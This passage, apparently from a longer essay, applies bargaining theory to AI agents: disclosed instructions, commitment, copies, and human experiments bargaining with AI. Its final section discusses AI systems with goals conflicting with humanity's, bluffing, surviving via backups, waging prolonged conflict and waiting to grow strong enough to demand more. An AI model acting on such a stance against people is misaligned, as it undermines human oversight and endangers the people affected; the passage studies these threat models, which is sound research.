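for the most patient agent, where a_1 and a_2 are the shares A would get from the least and the most patient agents. With 16.7% and 4.8%, this is 12.5 months.

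### Shown instructions, many copies and sudden changes

An agent could avoid the wait by showing A its instructions. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* analyses players who can make disclosure depend on what the other side commits to do. They reveal their private information and carry out the agreed actions, and anyone who breaks the arrangement is punished and learns nothing. This allows some efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would otherwise rule out. An agent might reveal its discount rate only to a counterparty already bound to the split that goes with that rate. Two programs could do this more easily than a program and a person, although a person could sign a contract or send an agent of their own.

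The patient agent would save 3.1% of the surplus by proving its rate on the first day, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for outside verification. Showing a copy of its instructions would not prove the rate, because an impatient owner can show the same text. Owners also cannot rely on keeping the real text secret. In a negotiation competition that MIT Sloan describes, opponents tricked some agents into revealing private information.

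Even genuine instructions show only how the agent will behave, not what waiting costs its owner. If A could verify them and the owner could not change them, an impatient owner would also write in 0.5%, and would get 95.2% at once instead of 83.3%. All owners would then give patient instructions, so A would learn nothing about any owner's waiting costs. A would still have to concede, because the agent would hold out.

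An owner could forbid its agent to accept less than a fixed share, which would make it a stubborn type by design. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, predicts that machine intelligence will change how well parties can make credible commitments. If many owners imposed such limits, stubborn bargainers would no longer be rare, and the argument that their rarity brings immediate agreement would not apply.

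The same power to commit could let an AI agent keep the unbreakable silence that Admati and Perry's model requires and that human bargainers can seldom promise. An owner can program an agent to ignore every message until a given date. But the owner can switch the agent back on, and would gain by doing so once the silence had begun, so A has a reason to keep calling the owner. The commitment therefore holds only to the extent that the owner can't interfere.

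Many copies of one agent can bargain at the same time, and their counterparties may share what they learn. If the copies all work for one owner, a reputation won in one deal carries over to the next, which makes bluffing more tempting. In the example where the agent's rate is either 2% or 0.5%, suppose a second deal of the same size comes up when the silence ends, with a counterparty who has seen how the first went. An impatient agent would then profit twice from imitating a patient one. To deter it, the silence would have to last 12.6 months, compared with 6.7 months for a single deal. With nine later deals instead of one, it would have to last 44 months.

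If the copies work for different owners, A can use their records to learn the model's habits, but not any one owner's costs. Knowing those habits still helps A interpret a refusal. Suppose the records show that the model refuses a certain opening offer 90% of the time when its owner is patient and 60% of the time when its owner is not. If A initially thought there was a 50% chance that the owner was patient, a refusal would raise that to only 60%. Without the records, A might have assumed that only patient owners refuse and conceded at once.

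All of this assumes that the agent doesn't change while A is learning about it. A person's patience may drift, but an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight, and a developer can replace the model behind every copy at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* predicts that the shares it measured for particular models will need measuring again as developers update them. If an owner had a 10% chance each month of rewriting its agent's instructions, the original instructions would last through a 6.7-month silence only about half the time. A might then do better to wait for a change than to concede, just as bargainers wait when they expect news about each other's costs.

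### How people bargain with AI agents

In experiments so far where people bargain with AI agents, both sides have been told how much each would lose from delay. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people divide 100 points with another person or with an agent based on a GPT model. The first mover made the first and third offers, the other player made the second, and each delay cut the first mover's points by 40% and the other player's by 60%. If both cared only about points, the first mover would ask for 84 and get it immediately.

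People did not reach agreement sooner with other people than with the agent, but they offered the agent less. In a third group, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. People in this group did not offer the agent significantly more than people did when its earnings benefited nobody, but they accepted its unfair offers more often and reached agreement earlier.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, also found lower offers, though their experiment contained no AI. In the experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each player saw their opponents labelled as human or AI but didn't know their own label. When people labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering the human 3.3 points and the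 supposed AI 2.4. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms and partly because the others left them out.

Describing the AI as acting for a human hardly changed the gap, which was £0.148 a round compared with £0.160 for an independent AI, though the data could not quite rule out a modest effect. Fu and colleagues likewise found no significant increase in offers when a person stood to gain. Owners should therefore expect low opening offers to their agents whether or not they mention whom the agent represents.

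A can separate the types only with an offer that the impatient agent would accept. If A offers less out of dislike for the machine, both types refuse, and A learns nothing about the agent's patience. In the low-rate example the separating offer is 83.3%, and judging by this evidence, an offer that generous to an AI would be very unusual.

People may also interpret firmness differently when it comes from a machine. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Jin in which people adjusted their counter-offers less against an algorithm than against a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. Someone who thinks this way would take a refusal as information about what the good is worth rather than how long the owner can wait. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes an experiment on a guessing game in which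 the winning number is a fraction of the average guess, so perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them chose zero. If people also expect AI agents to be rational in bargaining, they may mistake a delay caused by the model's habits or lack of a clock for a deliberate signal.

### Conflict between humans and AI as a failed bargain

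An AI system that pursued its own goals would have no owner whose costs A could infer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He asks why conflict with them would turn violent, since war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over.

His answer starts from the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute and each side is equally likely to win the rest. War is then worth 40% to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if the sides disagree about who would win, there may be no split that both would accept. If the AI side puts its chances at 70%, it will demand at least 56%. If the humans put theirs at 60%, they will demand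 at least 48%, and the two demands add up to 104%.

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about the odds in a war between them, because no one can convert an AI system's test score into a chance of victory, there has never been such a war, and researchers cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings. He considers the objection that both sides might be equally uncertain and so agree about the odds. He answers that they may draw different conclusions from the same data, that humans will tend to be overconfident, and that both sides have reasons to bluff.

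The private information in his argument concerns the chance of victory, not the cost of waiting. The online AI Safety Book adds uncertainty about what a conflict would cost, which is closer to hidden patience. Suppose both sides know that each is equally likely to win. War would reduce the value of victory by a fifth for the humans, and by either a fifth or a fiftieth for the AI system, which might recover easily from backups. The humans don't know which. War is then worth 40% of what is at stake to the humans, and either 40% or 49% to the system. The humans can offer the system 49% and be sure of peace, or offer 40% and risk war. Offering 40% is better for them if they think there is less than a 45% chance that the system's costs are low. A faces the same choice when B's patience is hidden, except that the risk is delay instead of war. If the system kept up a limited conflict for a long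 time, that would be evidence that its costs were low, as a long strike can be.

Some researchers doubt that private information deserves this much attention. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that there is none and that every commitment is fully credible. The paper acknowledges that neither assumption is realistic but suggests that dropping them would not change which remedies look most promising. One of these remedies is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The claim about remedies is a judgment, not a result, and it does not contradict Goldstein's account of the causes.

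Conditional disclosure suggests another objection, that software may be able to prove things about itself that a human government cannot. But a system can prove only what someone can interpret. People may be able to read instructions in plain language, but they cannot currently read a disposition that training has left in a model's billions of numerical settings. Goldstein recommends more research on interpreting AI systems and better tests of what they can do. Better tests of military ability would help the sides agree about who would win, but would not reveal how much a system loses by waiting.

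Even perfect information would not always be enough to secure a deal. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow more powerful, perhaps suddenly, so humans could not trust a system to keep to today's terms once it was strong enough to demand better ones. He notes that a declining power may attack early for this reason. Growing power also makes a delay harder to interpret. Suppose a system discounts at 2% a month, but the share it can demand grows by 3% a month. It gains by waiting, as would any system that discounted at less than 3% a month. If it refuses an offer and falls silent, the humans cannot tell whether it is patient or expects to be stronger soon, and it grows stronger each month they spend finding out.
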